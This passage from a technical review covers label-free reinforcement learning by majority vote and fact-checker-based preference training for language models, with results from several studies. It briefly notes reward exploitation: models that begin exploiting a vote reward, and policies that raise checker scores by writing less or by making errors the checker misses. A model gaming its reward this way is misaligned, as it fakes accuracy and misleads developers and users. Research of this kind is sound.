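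Tuning delays the collapse but hasn't prevented it on large datasets. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples across five confidence and voting rewards, and training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

### How closely votes track true labels

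Before any collapse, majority voting often does almost as well as true labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, gathered published results and computed how much of the gain from true labels each label-free method recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score with the method}-\text{base score}}{\text{score with true labels}-\text{base score}}$$

| Method | Settings | Range of recovery (%) | Mean (%) |
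|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, TTRL | 2 | 109–111 | 110 |
| Majority vote, Shafayat and colleagues | 4 | 55–100 | 81 |
| Majority vote, in the INTUITOR experiments | 2 | 69–98 | 83 |
| Self-certainty, INTUITOR | 6 | 76–111 | 96 |
| Modified vote, RESTRAIN | 2 | 81–97 | 89 |

TTRL trains a model on the test questions without their answers. Its figures are too favourable because the comparison model trained on other problems. The lowest figure, 55 percent, is for Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO at the end of training, when the collapse had already lowered its accuracy.

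Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once rewarding the model's majority answer and once rewarding the true answer. At the start, the majority answer was right on only 34 percent of the training problems. Yet after 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500, a standard math test, had risen by 23.7 points with majority-answer rewards and 26.2 points with true-answer rewards.

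The two runs differed more when the answer at test time was chosen by majority vote among 64 samples. Accuracy then rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent in the run trained on majority votes and to 84.5 percent in the run trained on true answers. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

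The calculation with the 50 percent false answer treats each problem separately, and by that calculation, training should make the model worse if two thirds of the labels are wrong. Wilson and colleagues argue for looking at the whole batch instead, because one update to shared parameters combines the gradients from hundreds of problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems account for the rest.

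A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems that gave a usable training signal, yet the combined update raised the expected accuracy on 82 percent of them. Whether training goes wrong depends on how the errors combine across problems. Their total grows in proportion to the number of errors if they share a direction, but only to the square root of that number if their directions are unrelated, because they partly cancel.

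Let a fraction ε of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels. Let $s_e$ be the typical size of the error such a label causes, counting only the part at right angles to the true-label update, and $s_g$ the typical size of a true-label gradient. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between pairs of errors and between pairs of true-label gradients. The size of the combined error relative to the true-label update, $R$, is then given by

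$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 30 percent of labels are wrong, errors and gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g=0.02$. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e=0$), $R$ is 0.22 for a batch of 256 and 0.08 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients ($\rho_e=0.02$), $R$ is 0.35 for the smaller batch and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

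On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on the others. The errors of the majority vote had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards produce. The estimated cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average true-label update, where 1 means the same direction, was within sampling error of 1 for all five Qwen and Llama models tested.

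A more direct test corrupts true labels in two ways. One flips the reward of randomly chosen solutions. The other flips the reward of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, so every flipped reward pushes the model toward shorter solutions. The table gives the cosine similarity between the update from corrupted labels and the update from true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Cosine |
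|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| True labels, 20% flipped at random | 1.011 |
| True labels, 20% flipped by length | 0.287 |
| True labels, 31% flipped by length | −0.129 |
| A trained reward model | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | 0.902 |
| Length alone | −0.415 |

The estimate can exceed 1 because of sampling error. A negative value means that the update points away from the one that true labels would give. Flipping rewards at random preserves the direction of training, but flipping the same share of them based on length ruins it.

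Rahman and colleagues tested errors closer to those of a real vote by replacing the true answer, on a chosen share of problems, with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept most of their gains with up to 70 percent of the labels corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse when 50 percent or more were corrupted. Error cancellation alone does not predict this difference between models, so the starting model matters too.

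The account also explains the early phase of training better than the collapse. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted 26 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after several hundred. Over nine steps of the majority-vote run, gradient errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true-label gradients and 0.001 for random rewards, so the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than a random walk. As a policy collapsed towards answering 0 to every question, the errors would become strongly aligned, because every wrong label would push towards the same output. That would fit the theory, but nobody in these studies measured the gradients during a collapse.

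### Spurious rewards and contaminated tests

A rise in accuracy under majority voting does not prove that the votes caused it. Rahman and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones, and that methods that work on one model family often fail on others. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models, including the one they trained, can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness. In their measurements, a random reward produced no consistent gradient direction, but they left out the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which can introduce its own bias. Comparing the majority-vote run with a random-reward run would show how much the votes contribute.

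Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains. In the recovery figures, rewarding self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 4.6 to 62.1 percent on two mathematics tests, compared with 65.4 percent for true labels. Because the model improved this much without correct answers, it could probably already solve many of the problems but wasn't presenting its answers as the grader required. Training on true labels would fix that too, so recovering 95 percent of the true-label gain is less impressive than it sounds.

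Contamination is a related concern because if a model saw the test problems in pretraining, almost any reward might lead it to produce the memorized answers. Wilson and colleagues compared MATH-500 with their 29,000 training problems and found one exact copy and 22 close matches. Only three of the 134 hardest test problems overlapped, and leaving them out hardly changed the results. This rules out leakage from their own training set but not from the data Qwen's developers used for pretraining.

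Results on other models and subjects are therefore more informative, but mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics, and self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Shafayat and colleagues had more success with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 52.7 to 58.5 percent, compared with 59.0 percent with true labels.

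Rahman and colleagues also made the method work on a small Llama model by preparing it first. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then used SFT on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model. SFT on final solutions without the reasoning did not make this possible, even after the same extra pretraining. This is good evidence that the method relies on abilities the model already has, and it makes a purely Qwen-specific explanation less likely.

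### Keeping the training stable

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 percent of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on that portion peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at about the same point. This method needs very few labels.

They also tried collecting all the votes once, from the starting model, and keeping those labels fixed. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes from the current model. Wilson and colleagues recommend using the current model's votes, because at step 20 labels from the starting model produced only 63 percent of the update that true labels would have, compared with 98 percent for current ones. The findings may be compatible, since a weaker update in roughly the right direction acts like a lower learning rate, and fixed labels can't drift towards a single answer along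 with the model being trained.

Easier problems also help. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO's problems on which the base model's samples agreed most, which can be selected without true answers. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to the level reached by training on the full set with true answers. The reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from finding a shortcut.

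Training on very few problems also avoids collapse. He and colleagues trained on DAPO subsets of different sizes for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model started to exploit the reward. In another run, they picked 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet accuracy on two other competition tests had improved. This result is hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' expectation that errors accumulate when the same problems are used repeatedly. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes a few answers without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half that of the run on 512.

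More elaborate methods change the vote or the reward. RESTRAIN, which adds penalties to majority voting, raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 38.0 to 51.0 percent across six tests, compared with 51.4 percent for training with true labels. On OctoThinker-8B, it reached 35.8 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for true labels. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to confident samples and makes smaller updates on problems where the samples nearly all agree. This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three mathematics tests from 33.2 to 53.8 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for plain voting. Training with the true answers to the same test questions gave 78.7 percent. That figure includes any answers the model memorized, but the two-point gain is still only a small part of the difference between plain voting and training with true answers.

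To judge in advance whether a model is suitable for training, He and colleagues propose counting the training steps until the reward agrees with the true answers less than 1 percent of the time. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training on true labels, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens. They describe the test as needing no true labels, but it compares the reward with true answers, so a developer without any would have to detect this drop in agreement some other way.

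### Agreement about facts

All these experiments used mathematics, science or puzzle problems with short final answers. None measured whether a model's statements about people, places or dates became more accurate, and there is reason to expect the method to work less well on such statements.

In mathematics, different routes to an answer provide some independent checks. One sample may use algebra and another may try cases, and a slip in one need not recur in the other. A model recalling the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize doesn't have different routes to the answer. If it has wrongly learned 1903, 64 samples give hardly more evidence than one. Some methods take votes across rewordings of a question, which can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded.

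Error cancellation offers only partial protection. A wrong date for Curie and a wrong capital for Australia probably push the parameters in unrelated directions, so a large batch of such errors might do little general damage. But in mathematics, training on the rest of the batch also corrects wrong answers, because the problems share methods. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, although the model never trained on those problems. Training on other people's biographies, by contrast, would not teach the model the date of Curie's prize. Wilson and colleagues predict that majority voting will fail where errors have a common source, such as a popular misconception, but they did not test this.

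Their main comparison also leaves out problems on which the model never found the true answer, since true labels give no signal there. Majority voting still trains on these problems. Including them raised the relative size of the error from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimated average direction stayed close to that of true labels. On factual questions, models commonly fail to produce the right date in any of their answers, and voting then reinforces the most frequent wrong date.

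Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Grouping free-text answers by meaning extends voting somewhat, but a biography contains dozens of claims and has no single answer to count. Methods for long texts therefore rank whole biographies by the model's confidence in their individual claims.

Disagreement among a model's answers is more informative than agreement. If its samples name 1903, 1911 and 1921 about equally often, the model has not reliably learned the date, and abstaining or searching would be safer than giving any of the three. Training on majority votes gradually removes this signal, because it rewards the model for giving one answer consistently, whether or not it has learned the correct one. A developer who wants to use disagreement to decide when the model should abstain would do better to measure it before such training.

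## Preference pairs built by automated fact-checking

A program that looks up facts can catch errors, such as a wrong date, that a model may miss when it grades its own answers or takes a vote among them. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced FactTune, which uses such a program to label preference pairs and then trains a model on them with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter models in their experiments are long out of date, but later methods follow much the same steps.

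Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) originally built the fact-checker, described in *FActScore*, to evaluate biographies written by language models, because checking each one by hand cost about $4. A model's FActScore is its factual precision against a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, averaged over only the prompts it answers.

### One biography through the pipeline

Tian and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. According to this text, Ma was born in Paris in 1951, plays the flute, has performed at the Sydney Opera House, made albums with the violinist Lang Lang and began his career at ten. GPT-3.5 splits the text into atomic claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". The program retrieves passages from the Wikipedia article on Ma, and a small fact-checking language model classifies each claim as supported by those passages or not.

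Suppose the flutist biography contains seven claims, and the checker accepts only the birthplace and the Sydney concert. Its factual precision is 2/7, or 0.29. A second sample contains four claims: Ma is a cellist, he was born in Paris, he was born in 1955, and he attended Yale. Only the last is wrong, since he went to Harvard, so this sample scores 0.75. It becomes the chosen answer, and the flutist biography becomes the rejected one.

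FactTune sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the whole set could yield 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. FactTune then trained the model with SFT on all the sampled biographies, followed by DPO on the pairs. Because all the checking happens before training, a slow checker doesn't slow the training itself. A live reward, such as the later VeriScore, has to check new answers while training runs.

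### Errors at each stage

An answer's score depends on how the extraction step splits it into claims. For example, "Made albums with the violinist Lang Lang" contains two claims, that the albums exist and that Lang Lang is a violinist (he is a pianist), but the splitter might return them as one. An early mistake can also be counted several times. If a biography invents an award, every later claim about the award ceremony fails the fact-check too.

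A fact-checker can mark a true claim as unsupported if retrieval misses the evidence. One model correctly wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper Românul. Min and colleagues' human annotators marked the claim as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does. A program that searches only the subject's page would make the same mistake.

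The judging model may then misread the retrieved passages. Min and colleagues report that their best estimators came within two points of the human FActScore, but that figure is an average over many biographies, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Preference pairs depend on the scores of single answers, where the errors need not cancel. Some checkers also err mostly in one direction. A 7-billion-parameter judge with retrieved passages gave ChatGPT a score of 75.4 percent, while human annotators gave it 58.3 percent. Accepting a claim only if a second method agreed lowered the score to 58.7 percent.

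The score would have problems even if the checker were perfect. It gives every claim equal weight, so calling Ma a flutist lowers the score no more than getting the year of a concert wrong. Min and colleagues also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a policy can raise its precision by ending its biographies early.

Ranking discards the size of the score difference. An answer scoring 0.75 is preferred to one scoring 0.71 just as it is to one scoring 0.29, although noise in the checker could easily reverse the closer comparison. DPO then treats each answer as a unit. In the example, it makes the false claim about Yale more probable because that claim is in the chosen answer, and it makes "born in Paris" less probable where that appears in the rejected one.

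### Scoring claims without Wikipedia

FactTune has a second version that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a language model answers it 20 times. The program groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share in the largest group. If 14 of the 20 answers are 1955, the score is 0.7. The biography's score is the average over its claims. The questions must be specific, because one like "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball even if the model consistently identifies Ma as a cellist.

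As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the largest group of answers. A biography that gives 1951 and one that gives 1955 would both earn 0.7 for the date. The score therefore favours biographies about topics on which the model answers consistently, but does little to distinguish right from wrong statements on the same topic. Like majority voting, it also rewards errors the model makes consistently. In the Llama-2 experiments, the 20 answers came from the older Llama-1 7B, so the scorer was not strictly the model being trained.

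### What FactTune changed

Tian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 59 other people and on questions about 50 medical conditions. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, as counted by the automated checker. Chat is Meta's assistant version of the model, trained with RLHF.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision (%) | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision (%) |
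|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
| Chat (RLHF) | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8 | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| FactTune, self-agreement | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |

With Wikipedia as the reference, the model made fewer than half as many mistakes in biographies as after SFT and stated more correct facts. Training on self-agreement removed about as many mistakes, but the model made 13 claims per biography instead of 17, as one would expect from a signal that rewards keeping to safe subjects. On medical questions, self-agreement helped about half as much as checking against Wikipedia.

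Sample biographies from the Llama-1 version show the gains and their limits. After SFT, the model wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both FactTune versions correctly gave Aden, in Yemen. But the Wikipedia version wrote that Greta Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in. The same biography names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences, and repeating safe material can also raise precision.

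The checker that labelled the training pairs also scored these results, so part of the gain could come from the policy learning to make errors the checker misses. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave people the relevant Wikipedia article and asked them to count the facts and the errors in answers from Llama-1 7B.

| Llama-1 7B | SFT (%) | FactTune, Wikipedia (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
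| Biographies, people | 58.2 | 84.6 | 26.4 |
| Biographies, checker | 66.9 | 92.1 | 25.2 |
| Medical, people | 66.2 | 83.8 | 17.6 |
| Medical, checker | 53.4 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

Human checkers confirmed the whole gain on biographies and about two thirds of the gain on medical questions. This is good evidence that the model became more accurate and did not just learn to score well with the program. They did not check the self-agreement version, however, and they also relied on Wikipedia, so any gaps in its articles would affect their judgments as well as the program's.

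### Why Chat is not a fair opponent

FactTune with Wikipedia had a 58 percent lower share of incorrect claims than Chat on biographies and a 40 percent lower share on medical questions. This comparison doesn't show that automated labels are better than human ones, because the labels differed in more than their source. Meta's labels recorded people's general preferences across a wide range of requests, and people who give such preferences often overlook factual errors. FactTune's labels measured only factual precision, on the same two kinds of prompt as the test. The two models also had different SFT data and training procedures.

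Tian and colleagues also applied FactTune to Chat, which raised its precision from 74.8 to 83.1 percent on biographies and from 63.6 to 68.2 percent on medical questions. The automated labels therefore improved Chat's precision beyond what its human preference training had achieved. Tian and colleagues did not run a controlled test comparing automated with human labels. Such a test would have people fact-check the same pairs of answers, train a second copy of the same SFT model on their labels, and compare the two policies.

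### When better answers make a worse model

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on more factual answers makes it more factual. Llama-2 7B wrote much more accurate biographies when it could consult retrieved Wikipedia passages than when it wrote from memory. The researchers trained the model on both kinds of biography, then tested it without retrieval on 183 people, from famous to obscure.

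| Llama-2 7B | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| No training, with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on retrieval-based biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, retrieval-based preferred to own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

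Ranking the model's own samples, as FactTune does, raised the score to 41.6. Training on pairs in which the chosen biography was written with retrieval and the rejected one from memory lowered the score to 23.5, although the chosen biographies were far more accurate. The resulting model made 14 more false claims per biography than the one trained on self-ranked pairs and almost three fewer correct ones, so length alone doesn't explain its lower score.

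Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieved text that the model had not learned. Consider a biography of a little-known actress that lists her birthplace, her school and five film roles, all copied from Wikipedia. Since the model can't connect these details to anything it has learned about her, it can learn only that biographies of obscure people contain such details, and it will make some up when asked about another obscure person. The model's own samples, by contrast, contain few true statements that it hasn't already learned, so ranking them trains it to make some of its usual statements more often than others.

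A later experiment reproduced the harm but suggested a different cause. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, 39 percent of the model's sentences were correct, down from 49 percent. It wrote nearly twice as many correct sentences but almost three times as many incorrect ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the decline. DPO increases whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and here the most consistent difference was that the chosen answers were written with a document available.

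Two further results support this account. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both answers in each pair, training raised the share of correct sentences to 59 percent, even though the policy had written neither answer. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, SFT on the retrieval-based biographies lowered the score by only about two points compared with SFT on the model's own biographies. Most of the decline appeared when DPO used pairs that contrasted the two sources. Neither study fully separates the explanations, because the retrieved documents changed both the facts in the chosen answers and the way those answers were written.

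### What unfamiliar facts do to a model

Other work supports the claim that unfamiliar facts do harm by themselves. In controlled experiments, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models took much longer to learn new facts through SFT than to learn examples that matched what they already knew. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what models knew about the old ones, while knowledge of the new people built up more slowly.

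Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model invents confident details if those examples contain them, and tends to abstain if the examples contain "I don't know". Lin and colleagues' explanation is similar.

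The newest explanation emphasizes interference between memories more than earlier ones do. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it already knew before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

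To find the cause, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo plus Pasadena), and others had random codes. With a million invented places, city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes lowered it by at most four. With 10,000 places, making the names gradually less city-like reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. The names should not have mattered if the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge or from running out of storage.

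Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Let $k_x$ be the network's internal representation of a place $x$ and $u_y$ the output direction of a country $y$. A training step of size η on a new fact, with place $x_j$ and country $a_j$, changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $x_h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_{x_j},\,k_{x_h}\rangle$$

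where $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the similarity of the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece, because the network represents Bergadena and Milan alike. A random code resembles no city, so learning its country leaves Milan almost untouched.

These experiments count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. They show that learned guessing is a poor explanation for lost knowledge, but they don't measure how often a model invents details about people it never learned about, which is what Lin and colleagues try to explain. A model could both lose knowledge and learn to guess in the same training run.

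Kaplan and colleagues also found two remedies. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93 percent. For developers who want the model to learn the new facts, a KL penalty towards a snapshot from early in fine-tuning reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from 15 points to two. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the dataset behind AlpacaFarm, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points with the penalty, which also gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score.

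### Separating factual requests from the rest

Lin and colleagues based their full method, FLAME, on the lesson of the pilot. A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice, and a fact-checker is of little use for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. They therefore used a fine-tuned Llama-2 70B to classify whether each of 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant required factual knowledge, and it identified 1,013 that did.

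For these factual instructions, the SFT data consists of the pretrained model's own answers, which avoids teaching it unfamiliar facts. The other instructions keep their human-written answers. In the DPO stage, the policy grades its own answers to all instructions to form preference pairs, as in self-rewarding training. For factual instructions, a retrieval-based checker also pairs the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision. Lin and colleagues drop such a pair if the answers' helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point out of five, so that preferring the truer answer doesn't teach the model to be less helpful.

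The table gives the results for Llama-2 70B. The win rate is against the model with ordinary SFT and DPO, on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Model | Win rate (%) | FActScore, biographies | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | not given | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
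| Ordinary SFT, DPO on factual pairs only | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 66.2 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Ordinary training made the model more helpful but less accurate. FLAME raised FActScore by 5.6 points without reducing helpfulness, and it gained six to seven points on two wider sets of factual questions. But it recovered only about half of the precision that ordinary training had lost on biographies. For a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model wrote a long biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short biography.

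Llama-2 Chat did worse than the SFT model here but better in FactTune's test of biographies. The two tests used models of different sizes and different SFT baselines. Tian and colleagues also asked only about well-known people, while Lin and colleagues included obscure ones, about whom a model that writes long answers has to make up more. The conflicting results are another reason not to judge human labels by the Chat comparison.

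Lin and colleagues also tested how much the separation contributes. When they built factual DPO pairs from all instructions, the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8 percent while FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8. The separation therefore mainly protects helpfulness in the DPO stage, although it improved both measures in SFT. Sorting individual sentences as well, so that the checker would skip phrases such as "Of course", made the results worse, probably because the sorting was unreliable.

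The checker used to build the factual pairs was weak. Lin and colleagues compared its ranking of answers by number of errors with a human ranking. The Kendall correlation was 0.34, which means it put about 67 percent of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Building each pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers probably helped, since a large gap in scores is less likely to be noise. An automated checker of similar design measured the FActScore gains, and FLAME reports no human count of errors like the one for FactTune.

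### Masking sentences

Mask-DPO addresses the problem of the false claim about Yale in the chosen answer. Gu and colleagues use a trained annotator, ANAH-v2, to mark each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the larger share of correct sentences still becomes the chosen one, but only some of its sentences enter the loss. In place of DPO's score for the whole answer, the method uses

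$$s(y_c)=\beta\!\!\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(c_i\mid x,c_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i\mid x,c_{<i})},\qquad s(y_r)=\beta\!\!\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{incorrect}}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(r_i\mid x,r_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_i\mid x,r_{<i})}$$

where $c_i$ and $r_i$ are the sentences of the chosen and rejected answers. Training no longer raises the probability of errors in the chosen answer or lowers that of true sentences in the rejected one. A sentence such as "Ma was born in Paris in 1951" still gets a single label for one true claim and one false one. Such sentences are common. Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported claims.

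Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions on other topics. The table gives the share of correct sentences according to ANAH-v2 and the share of supported claims according to FActScore.

| Training | ANAH-v2 (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the Instruct model | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4 | 23.4 |
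| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Masking added nine points when measured with ANAH-v2 but only two with FActScore. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the smaller figure is the safer estimate. Mask-DPO still scored highest on both measures, so the policy did not simply learn to exploit one checker.

The model's FActScore on biographies, which were absent from its training data, rose from 30.3 to 39.4, close to the 40.5 of the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. It improved by writing less, with false claims falling from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune scored 38.0 when it was rerun on the same model, but kept 15.9 correct claims, so a user who wants information as well as accuracy might prefer it.

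Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's knowledge, not only which answers it tends to produce. They point out that the gap persists when ANAH-v2 picks the best of 256 sampled answers, with the trained model at 94 percent and the original at 81 percent. They reason that if training had only made good answers more frequent, enough samples from the original model should have closed the gap. But a model that has learned to leave out doubtful sentences would also produce best answers with fewer errors, without any new knowledge. This simpler explanation is hard to dismiss because the test topics did not appear in training.

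### Correcting preferences that already exist

Many developers already own large sets of preference pairs in which the chosen answer is sometimes the false one. F-DPO, which Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, edits such a set. Each answer gets a label, factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss to

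$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_r)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. The extra term keeps training from losing interest in factual pairs. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO pushes a pair at 0.7 percent of full strength once the scores $s$ differ by 5. With the λ of 100 that Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, the same pair still gets 99.3 percent.

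F-DPO takes its factuality labels from GPT-4o-mini, which is given the question and the answer but no retrieved evidence. A preferred answer containing an error that GPT-4o-mini would also make will therefore be labeled factual. The prompt also tells the model to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so an answer can get that label without saying anything false. Some of the 45,000 pairs in the final set are synthetic. A language model rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, which provided more pairs with a known difference.

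GPT-4o-mini also scored the results, and answers scoring below 5 out of 10 counted as hallucinated. Ordinary DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2 to 23.8 percent, while F-DPO lowered it to 8.2 percent. Swapping the mislabelled pairs without adding the extra term gave a rate of 17.6 percent. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models in the study, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before preference training.

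GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores on a sample of outputs, but some of its scores reflected something other than truth. One prompt asked for a playful guide to settling a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. GPT-4o-mini gave the model that complied a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal and unethical behaviour.

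F-DPO had mixed results on tests further from the training data. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 58.5 percent of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0 percent before training and 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO. F-DPO made little difference on AlpacaEval's instructions, where most models already had low hallucination rates. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out pairs, rose from 1.7 to 3.0 percent.

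## Reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward

FactTune and the methods that followed it check a fixed set of answers before preference training begins. Online reinforcement learning uses the checker to score new answers at every training step, so the feedback covers the model's current mistakes rather than those it made at the start. But the model also has thousands of chances to produce answers that the checker wrongly scores highly, and each time it does, training makes similar answers more likely.

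Suppose that once in 10,000 samples, the starting model writes a useless answer that the checker scores highly. FactTune draws ten samples per person, so it would probably miss that answer. If the answer scores one point more than every other answer and β is 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective raises its probability to 69 percent.

A live checker also has to be fast. VeriScore, published in 2024, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and looks each one up with Google Search, which takes about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs, and then used VeriScore as a training reward.

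### Precision, detail and relevance

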